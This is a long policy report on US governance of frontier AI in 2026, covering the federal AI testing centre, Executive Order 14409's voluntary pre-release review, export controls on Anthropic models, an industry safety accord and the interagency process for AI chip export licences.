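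The security agencies want intelligence services to examine models before release. These agencies include the National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. Their ally in the White House is Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials objected that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon.

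The White House science office, under Michael Kratsios, has a less distinct position but has gained a share of control over the testing centre. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with Commerce, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

The industry-friendly advisers include David Sacks, the former AI czar, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They fear that reviews will slow the companies down. Sacks also argued on Fox Business in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months, so the urgent job was to harden American systems. He is right that reviewing American models does nothing to stop a foreign one, but a review can help with that hardening by showing defenders which attacks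 are coming.

Two of the most powerful officials, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, belong to none of these groups. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that they have encouraged some oversight behind the scenes. The camps also don't divide neatly into promotion and safety. The Commerce Department is responsible for promoting AI, but it defends the civilian testers, partly because companies prefer them to the intelligence agencies.

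### One testing centre, three names

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, days after Biden signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute.

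In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under its new instructions, the centre became the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and was to look for security risks in American and foreign models. It was also to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, which is a promotional task. For a time the two jobs were compatible. In the autumn of 2025 the centre warned users about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in an unflattering evaluation that was also good publicity for DeepSeek's American rivals.

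An order of 29 September 2026, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, so CAISI became CAISSI.

Despite these changes, Congress has never written the centre's duties into law, and nobody in the government or the companies has to act on its findings, as *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out in the AI policy publication Transformer. Transformer also reports that many people rate the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. The staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

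### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic showed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find thousands of unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers, which alarmed security officials. That month the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. The removal left the centre without a director who knew the company when the government needed to understand its new model.

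On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called this a sharp reversal of the earlier hands-off policy. A few days later the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. A source told Axios, in *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, that the centre's staff had been told to take it down without being told why. The White House and Commerce would not say on the record whether the programme was still running, though Transformer's sources later said testing had continued throughout.

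Meanwhile, White House officials sent mixed messages in public. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Wiles and Sacks quickly played this down, and Hassett then told CNBC that nobody was proposing "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". The companies mostly wanted a settled process, and one industry source told Axios that they did not want to reinvent it with every breakthrough. The laboratories also saw cooperation as a way to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

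Officials had been drafting an executive order for months, and Trump was due to sign it on 21 May. He cancelled at the last minute, saying the order could weaken America's lead in AI. Allies of Silicon Valley in the administration had argued that it copied Biden's approach. Trump signed a shorter version on 2 June. The table below combines reports about more than one draft, so its middle column may include items that never appeared together in a single draft.

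| | Drafts before 21 May | Executive Order 14409, signed 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government review before release | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Must companies take part? | Yes, in an early unsigned draft | No |
| Reporting by companies | Required for the most powerful systems | Not required |
| Role of CAISI | A formal mandate | Not named; NIST's director is consulted |

The figures for the review window come from Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the compulsory draft from Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access*, and the rest of the middle column from The Next Web. Semafor quotes Politico calling the result the industry's latest victory. That is fair on the central question. The administration considered a compulsory review and chose a voluntary one, so it settled the matter rather than postponing it.

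The industry didn't get everything it wanted, however, because the government now had a say that it hadn't had before. Even a voluntary review can change a company's plans if refusing it looks risky. The law firm Skadden advised clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

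In Section 1 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI creates new national security problems.

Section 2 covers network defence. Within 30 days, the bodies responsible for military and civilian systems had to prioritise their cyber defence. CISA had to help state authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse, voluntary for companies, where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The section also covers grants and the hiring of security specialists.

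Section 3 covers the release of models and sets two tasks, which had a deadline of 60 days, or 1 August. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through Cairncross), the president's science adviser (Kratsios) and the Commerce Secretary (through the director of NIST).

The first task is to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and for setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models reach that level, after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, CISA and other defence officials. Commerce, which employs the testers, is not among those consulted, so it has no guaranteed voice in deciding which models need testing. Since the threshold is secret, outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies it equally to every company.

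The second task is a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It can also work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days thus come before the limited release, which may be well before the public one. If a company plans to give a model to fifty trusted partners on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government could start work on 2 August and finish when the partners get the model, leaving a month to fix any problems it found before the public release. The cut from 90 days is therefore less drastic than it looks if the company releases in stages. The order is unclear about a company that wants to release a model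 to everyone at once.

Choosing partners jointly also gives officials some influence over who gets a commercial head start. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this influence as a weapon, Tom's Hardware reports. The administration's feud with Anthropic makes the risk more than theoretical.

Section 3 ends by assuring the industry that nothing "in this section" authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The assurance applies only to Section 3, so it does not limit any of the government's other powers, including export controls.

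Under Section 4, the Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 contains the usual legal provisions, including one that prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order.

The order does not address most AI safety risks. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as summarised by the Center for American Progress, sorts the dangers of frontier models into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks. Section 3 of the order measures only hacking, one form of misuse, and has no test for help with biological weapons or for a model that escapes its makers' control. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) judged that AI safety was not the centrepiece. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), a commentary for the Arms Control Association, describes a "more cautious, custodial stance". Both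 readings can be right, since an administration can become more cautious about cyberattacks while ignoring the other dangers of AI.

A second directive, signed on 5 June, told the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agencies that judge whether a model is dangerous are therefore also under orders to obtain it quickly. An agency that wants a model for its offensive work has a reason to see it finished, whatever it thinks of releasing it to the public.

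People who wanted more protection criticised the order for relying on goodwill. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit group, asked Congress to make the review compulsory. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that no agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong. She wants third-party audits, whistleblower protection and regulators who can enforce safety plans, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*.

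### How export controls became a veto

Within weeks, the administration used a power that the order had not mentioned. The Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Claude model, and Anthropic had to suspend access to them. American export law lets the department require a licence before certain technology goes abroad, and lets it treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. This probably explains why an export rule could take a model offline entirely, since a company with customers and engineers from many countries may have no quick way to block only foreign citizens.

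CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and its new director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. It describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico's list of the officials who discussed the first response names Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, the head of export controls and three White House aides, but no one from CAISI.

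Fall met Anthropic and administration officials for technical talks the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles, who had favoured some oversight, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, and the models became available again. Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, continued to press for demands friendlier to industry and closer to Sacks's views. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, again with little involvement from the centre.

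This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who thinks the government must be able to stop a dangerous model, because the government acted quickly and could reverse its decision after talking to the company. But an export control is a poor substitute for a release rule. It is aimed at foreigners, although an American criminal can misuse a model just as easily. It has no published threshold, so the next company can't tell in advance whether it will be treated the same way. The industry had also just been promised that there would be no licensing, and it learned that it might need permission after all.

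The episode does not meet this report's standard for a resolved conflict. A real dispute was decided, but the decision applied to one company's models and lasted only until the balance of influence shifted. Nobody published the test results or the conditions for restoring access, so outsiders cannot measure how much the episode advanced AI promotion or safety.

### Reviews that nobody can read

In June officials also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. In August Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. A company might want this out of public spirit, but it might also prefer dealing with one competent federal tester to dealing with fifty states or a sudden export ban.

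The effects of the pause on publication are visible in the documents that companies release with new models. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses found by Britain's AI Security Institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found little, or it may have found a good deal and reported it only in private. The pause makes it impossible to tell which.

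A White House official confirmed on 3 August, two days after the deadline, that the voluntary review framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The official gave no details, and the framework was still secret in September.

Curi reports that by early October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put top models through the reviews, and that Commerce was managing the process. The June order, however, had given the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and only a consulting role to Commerce. Commerce kept the work, presumably because it had the testers and the companies' trust. This suggests that the order did not settle who should do the testing.

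### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. News reports differed on who was in charge. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as its two heads. ANI's *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) described four leaders, adding Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Michael. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described Clayton as the leader and the other three as members, while Curi called Kupor a co-chair.

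The December meeting clarified this. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists Clayton as chair and Michael, Kupor and Ferguson as vice chairs. Ruberry lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as further members, but not the Commerce Secretary.

The force reports to Trump and Wiles. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility for it. In his announcement, Trump told it both to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests of all Americans. Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran, was blunter about which comes first. "We need to win", he told Axios, and he said innovation must not meet a bottleneck. Clayton has called American leadership in AI "the most important thing for national security", which makes security a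 reason to promote AI.

The force is better placed to coordinate policy than what came before because it puts the rival camps in one group with a named chair, and Trump and his chief of staff can break a tie. However, it is temporary and its role is advisory. It includes Michael and Sacks, two prominent sceptics of regulation, but nobody from the centre that does the testing. Kupor has suggested that it might end by dividing AI regulation among several agencies. If so, the disputes about authority would continue after the force had gone.

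The force also inherited a voluntary accord that Trump had announced on 29 September with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented it as proof that the administration would rather work with companies than regulate them. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, is not part of the accord.

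The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that checks compliance.

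These are real commitments, and a reporter can check on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But they set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan notes. The parties also haven't defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's report. The last deadline falls one day before the task force's report is due, so the task force will be able to report that the companies hired auditors but will have little time to learn what the auditors found.

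Kupor and other officials answer that the accord can already be enforced. They say that if an outside auditor reports a danger straight to a company's board and the directors hide it, the directors may face penalties under securities law as severe as a regulator's. This is a serious argument because directors fear shareholder lawsuits. However, securities law protects investors from being misled. It does not protect a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with the company's model, and a company that honestly tells its investors about a risk may keep taking it. ABC News reports that the administration has also not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

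While the task force was getting started, the White House was building closer ties with the testing centre. Reuters reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Four weeks later, the Associated Press described an informal reporting line between the centre's staff and a White House office. By then Fall had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director.

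Events over the summer had shown that the testers badly needed to be closer to the people who decide. But if the arrangement is "informal", with staff working for Commerce on paper and for the White House in practice, Congress will find it hard to establish who changed or suppressed a finding. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the new task force and to a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs.

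### A FINRA for AI?

One alternative to White House control is a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers must belong to FINRA and pay its fees, and it writes rules, inspects firms and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve the rules and can overturn the penalties. Clayton, who heads the task force, oversaw FINRA as SEC chair from 2017 to 2020.

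The first argument for copying it is that a body funded by industry fees can pay engineers what the laboratories pay them, and it doesn't have to wait for funding from Congress, which has kept the testing centre short of money. It can also rewrite its rules as the technology changes, which answers Kupor's objection that a rigid law would soon be obsolete. Membership would be compulsory, so no large developer could stay out the way Microsoft has stayed out of the accord.

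The first objection to a FINRA-style regulator for AI is that the industry is small. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a developer's proposal for private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counts only about five frontier laboratories. A regulator with five paying members would depend heavily on each. The institute suggests that with so few companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. It also thinks the hardest part is legal liability for severe harms, without which breaching the other duties would have few consequences.

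FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1996 the SEC found that it had failed to act against dealers who kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. The association then moved its regulators into a separate subsidiary. A private body, like a ministry, can have a dual mandate, and a FINRA-style regulator for AI would repeat the mistake if it also lobbied for its members.

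In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA, a private regulator, from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. The court found that a private body probably cannot exercise that much government power on its own. A private AI regulator could therefore set standards and inspect, but a decision to keep a model off the market would have to go to a government agency able to judge it, which would require a strong public testing centre.

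A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the centre license independent organisations to audit frontier models. Companies would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. This is weaker than FINRA, which can punish firms, and stronger than the accord, which lets a company hire any auditor it likes. Auditors who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, but the risk of losing their licence would discourage this.

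### Should the centre leave Commerce?

Much of the argument for moving the centre out of Commerce is that the department exists to create the conditions for economic growth, and testing that might delay a valuable product fits poorly with that purpose. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War (as the administration calls the Defense Department) or State. Energy has supercomputers, security expertise and existing agreements with AI companies. War and State know more about military use and diplomacy, respectively.

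The separations described in the previous section suggest that where the centre goes matters a great deal. The draft Great American AI Act would take it out of NIST but leave it within Commerce, under the same secretary. That would resemble the break-up of the offshore drilling agency, after which one politician still controlled both halves. Moving the centre to Energy would put it under a different secretary, though one who also has an interest in building data centres. An intelligence agency would be further from commercial interests but also from public view, and Commerce's warning that companies would be less willing to cooperate seems reasonable. Companies that sell to foreign governments would have the most to lose from giving an intelligence agency access.

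There is also a case for leaving the centre where it is and giving it legal protection. A second bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's existing duties into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it. That sum is the most that House rules would allow, although the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that the smaller sum would let the centre do much the same work "a little bit better". Legal protection might not stop a director from being fired in four days, but it would make it harder for a secretary to close the centre or take away its work without asking Congress.

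Of the two steps, the legal one looks more urgent. Officials removed Burns and halted publication using powers over the centre that no law limited, and officials would have the same powers over it in any department of the executive branch. A new statute could address the halt to publication directly by requiring the centre to publish its assessments, with secret details removed.

### Federal action against state laws

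The Great American AI Act stalled largely because most Democrats thought its clause on preemption, the rule by which federal law overrides state law, was too broad. Trump had already tried to restrain the states through a December 2025 executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testers, to list the state AI laws, including safety laws, that it considered too burdensome for the industry, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from those states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and Congress has been unwilling to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California's law on frontier models took effect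 in January 2026 as planned. Companies fairly complain that differing state rules are costly to follow, but the case for overriding those rules would be strongest if a federal rule served the same purpose, and the December order offered none.

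## How does the United States settle disputes over AI chip exports?

The United States has no agreed way to settle disputes about releasing AI models, but since 1995 it has had a detailed process for disputes about exporting sensitive technology, including AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods that have both civilian and military uses. Its mission includes security but also "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership", according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The same secretary oversees both BIS and the arm of Commerce that helps American companies sell abroad.

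The 1995 procedure lets the Defense, State and Energy departments challenge Commerce's decision on any export licence and appeal as far as the president. It is the closest thing Washington has to written rules for handling a dual mandate. Since January 2025, however, the White House and a few cabinet members have settled nearly every important question about AI chips outside this procedure.

### One application, step by step

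Suppose Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, applies to sell 5,000 of them to a data centre in Malaysia. Commerce wants to approve the sale, but Defense suspects the chips will end up in China. The timetable for resolving such disputes comes from Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). Congress wrote it into law in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of technology exporters by the think tank CSIS.

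| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Commerce sends the application to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy each advise approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, decides | 14 | 53 |
| First appeal | An official confirmed by the Senate appeals in writing | 5 | 58 |
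| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries decide by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Second appeal | The head of the losing department writes to the Commerce Secretary | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries decide by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Last appeal | The head of the losing department writes to the president | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to the 90 days that the order allows for resolving an application or referring it to the president, who has no deadline. Some delays don't count toward the 90 days, such as the time the applicant takes to supply missing information or officials take to check the foreign buyer.

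Commerce has the advantage early on. If Defense does not answer within 30 days with reasons and a legal basis, the order treats it as having no objection. The Operating Committee's chair decides disputes and only has to consider the departments' advice. A 1996 amendment introduced majority voting in the committee for commercial satellites and some jet-engine technology, but not for chips. The chair's decision is final if nobody appeals within five days.

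Commerce loses its advantage on appeal, because each department has one vote and the other three can defeat it if they all agree. The order has no rule for a two-two tie, which became possible when the State Department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the original fifth voter, in 1999. No department has a concurrence right, so Defense cannot block the Malaysian sale alone. It can only take the case to the president, which requires the defence secretary's own signature, so it will presumably save this for very important cases.

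The procedure sets a default outcome if a reviewing department does nothing, but not if Commerce does nothing. If Commerce leaves an application undecided, it is neither approved nor denied automatically, and the order's last section denies applicants any right to sue over it. The procedure also covers only licence applications. It does not determine which chips need a licence, and a different committee decides which foreign companies go on the Entity List, a blacklist of buyers for whom exporters need special permission.

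### What the official figures show

In fiscal 2023, BIS received 37,943 export license applications, denied 2% of them and took 38 days on average to process each one, according to JCtrans' *U.S. Export Licensing Backlog Delays AI Chip and High-Tech Equipment Shipments*. It approved 85%, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. It probably returned most of the rest without a decision. In 2025, it processed about 30,500 applications and took 62 days on average, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*.

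BIS calls this average expeditious because it is well under 90 days and close to the 2024 average of 60 days. A July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) compares it with the 2023 average and blames the bureau's present leadership for letting work "ground to a halt". The bureau has a point, because most of the increase came before the Trump administration took office.

But an average of completed cases leaves out applications that BIS has not decided. The US-China Business Council's survey *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found applications that had been pending for one to two years. Most of the companies said that comparable licences used to take one to three months. Only 30% thought that BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, against 47% for the other agencies that review exports. The council is a business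 group that lobbies for easier trade with China, but that bias would not explain why its members trust the other agencies, including the Pentagon, more than BIS. Transport Topics also reports that soon after the administration took office, officials told licensing staff to stop processing applications, and that the pause was still in force in March 2025.

There is no official count of disputes. The annual report for 2025 does not give the number of applications that went to the Operating Committee, were appealed, or reached the president, so outsiders cannot tell how often the security departments object or how often they win. The bipartisan *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, introduced in April 2026, would require regular figures on referrals and late cases.

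A department can win a dispute and later lose what it gained. Defense officials told the GAO's auditors that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the departments had agreed on them through the dispute procedure, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better information sharing would strengthen export controls, report says*. BIS replied that most of those conditions broke its guidance on standard terms. The auditors also found that the reviewing departments could not easily see everything BIS knew about an application, because BIS keeps the information in several systems. Commerce accepted their recommendations on both points.

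### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers: about 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and China and other arms-embargoed countries remained barred. The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models.

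In May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that American industry and allied governments had protested. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security called the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have suffocated the global AI industry. The security departments had no vote because the licensing procedure does not cover rules.

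By postponing the question, Commerce also weakened a second rule from January 2025. That rule was a response to the Chinese company Huawei, which had used a shell company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. It required chip factories to assume that any advanced chip they make needs an export licence unless they have checked the customer. But that assumption matters only where a licence requirement exists, and outside a short list of countries the requirement came from the diffusion rule. Once Commerce stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, a factory could again supply an unvetted company in a third country. Senator Elizabeth Warren made this argument in a letter described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), and complained that the diffusion rule still had no replacement after more than a year.

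On 12 May 2026 the GAO decided that the announcement about the diffusion rule was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The diffusion rule therefore remained legally in effect, according to the law firm Pillsbury. At the end of that month BIS confirmed that selling advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company requires a licence. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that officials disagreed about whether such sales had ever been allowed without one. In September the administration was still debating the diffusion rule's replacement, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*.

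### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the Biden administration's limits on chip sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company it would need a licence to sell the chip there. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences. Lutnick and others confirmed this, but weeks later BIS had still not issued any. In August Huang met Trump again, and Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. BIS lists the April licence requirement among its achievements for 2025 but does not mention the later events.

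The president settled this dispute by allowing the sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. The payment did not address the security departments' concerns, because it does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese army. It was also legally doubtful, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for export licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Lutnick said the aim of selling the chips was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology, so that they would write their software for Nvidia's chips and Huawei would struggle to find customers. Opponents answered that computing power is what Chinese AI developers most lack, so each chip sold helps them directly. Which side is right depends on whether a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia will buy less from Huawei. China's government soon discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, which suggests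 that it will support Huawei whatever chips Washington allows Nvidia to sell.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the United States. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20, by the export rules' measure. The government later gave the 25% a firmer legal basis by charging it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way to China.

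The security side got more from this decision. In January 2026 BIS moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, the buyer must show that it has security procedures, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of the company's sales to American customers. Outsiders could at least check the last condition if BIS published the volumes. Applications still go to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, but the president had announced the answer before they could object, and their final appeal is also to him.

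### Promoting exports with the same department

While it was loosening and tightening these controls, the administration set up a programme to sell American AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 told Commerce to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office, and the government can support the winners with loans and diplomacy. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, say the two policies complement each other, with controls keeping chips from adversaries and promotion spreading American systems among allies.

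Export promotion and export controls are complementary if officials can tell allies from middlemen, and the order leaves them to do that through the existing controls. A package has to comply with export law like any other sale, so the security departments are consulted on which packages to choose and keep their usual say over licences. BIS has also promoted exports directly. It says it played an important role in negotiating AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, in which the buyers accepted security commitments in return for chips. Its officials may later have to judge whether the buyers are keeping promises that the bureau helped to negotiate.

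### Megaspeed and the Entity List

The bureau has a strong record in court on smuggling. Its civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If convicted, they face up to 20 years in prison.

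The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 142 names to the Entity List in 2025, then none for more than a year. In September 2025 it also extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones. That rule covered tens of thousands more parties, according to *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026). The administration suspended it within weeks, after a trade truce with China.

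The longest dispute was over Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce to act since the autumn of 2025. Its sources say that Lutnick resisted for fear of escalating the trade war, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged him at a White House meeting two days after the November midterm elections. Commerce denies that the exchange took place. Bessent then said on television that the Treasury, War and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

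A committee of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, can add a company to the list by majority vote. State, Defense and the Treasury would have three of the five votes. If the Treasury had no vote, they were one short, and the Trade Representative never had one. But Commerce chairs the committee and issues the rule that carries out its decisions, so it can hold up a listing without winning a vote.

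Publicity ended the delay. Huang's personal ties to a Megaspeed employee became a national scandal in early November, and Commerce added the company to the Entity List on 23 November, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred. Officials had been warning of this risk for a year. The security agencies got their listing, but a smuggler could have moved many chips during the delay.

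### The November 2026 rule

By then the White House had also taken the job of replacing the diffusion rule away from Commerce. On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a new chip rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules, and the phrase reads like a disclaimer. Commerce still had to issue the rule because the 2018 act requires the president to use these powers primarily through that department.

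The rule took effect on 19 November. It formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, and tightens the checks on chip factories. Exporters now need a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power (roughly that of 760 H200 chips or more) to companies headquartered in China. This addresses a gap in the older rules, which largely failed to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by renting chips abroad. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

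Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The exemption helps AI promotion because an American cloud company can still build in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a BIS licence. It also rests on the assumption that American owners are safer, which the Super Micro charges make harder to accept without checks.

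In this case officials decided the substance of the dispute, and the written rule partly serves both goals. It is too early to call the dispute resolved. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and can change the rule afterwards. Outsiders cannot yet count the licences issued under the rule, and the Senate letter accuses BIS, which must issue them, of slowing the process so much that few licences get through.

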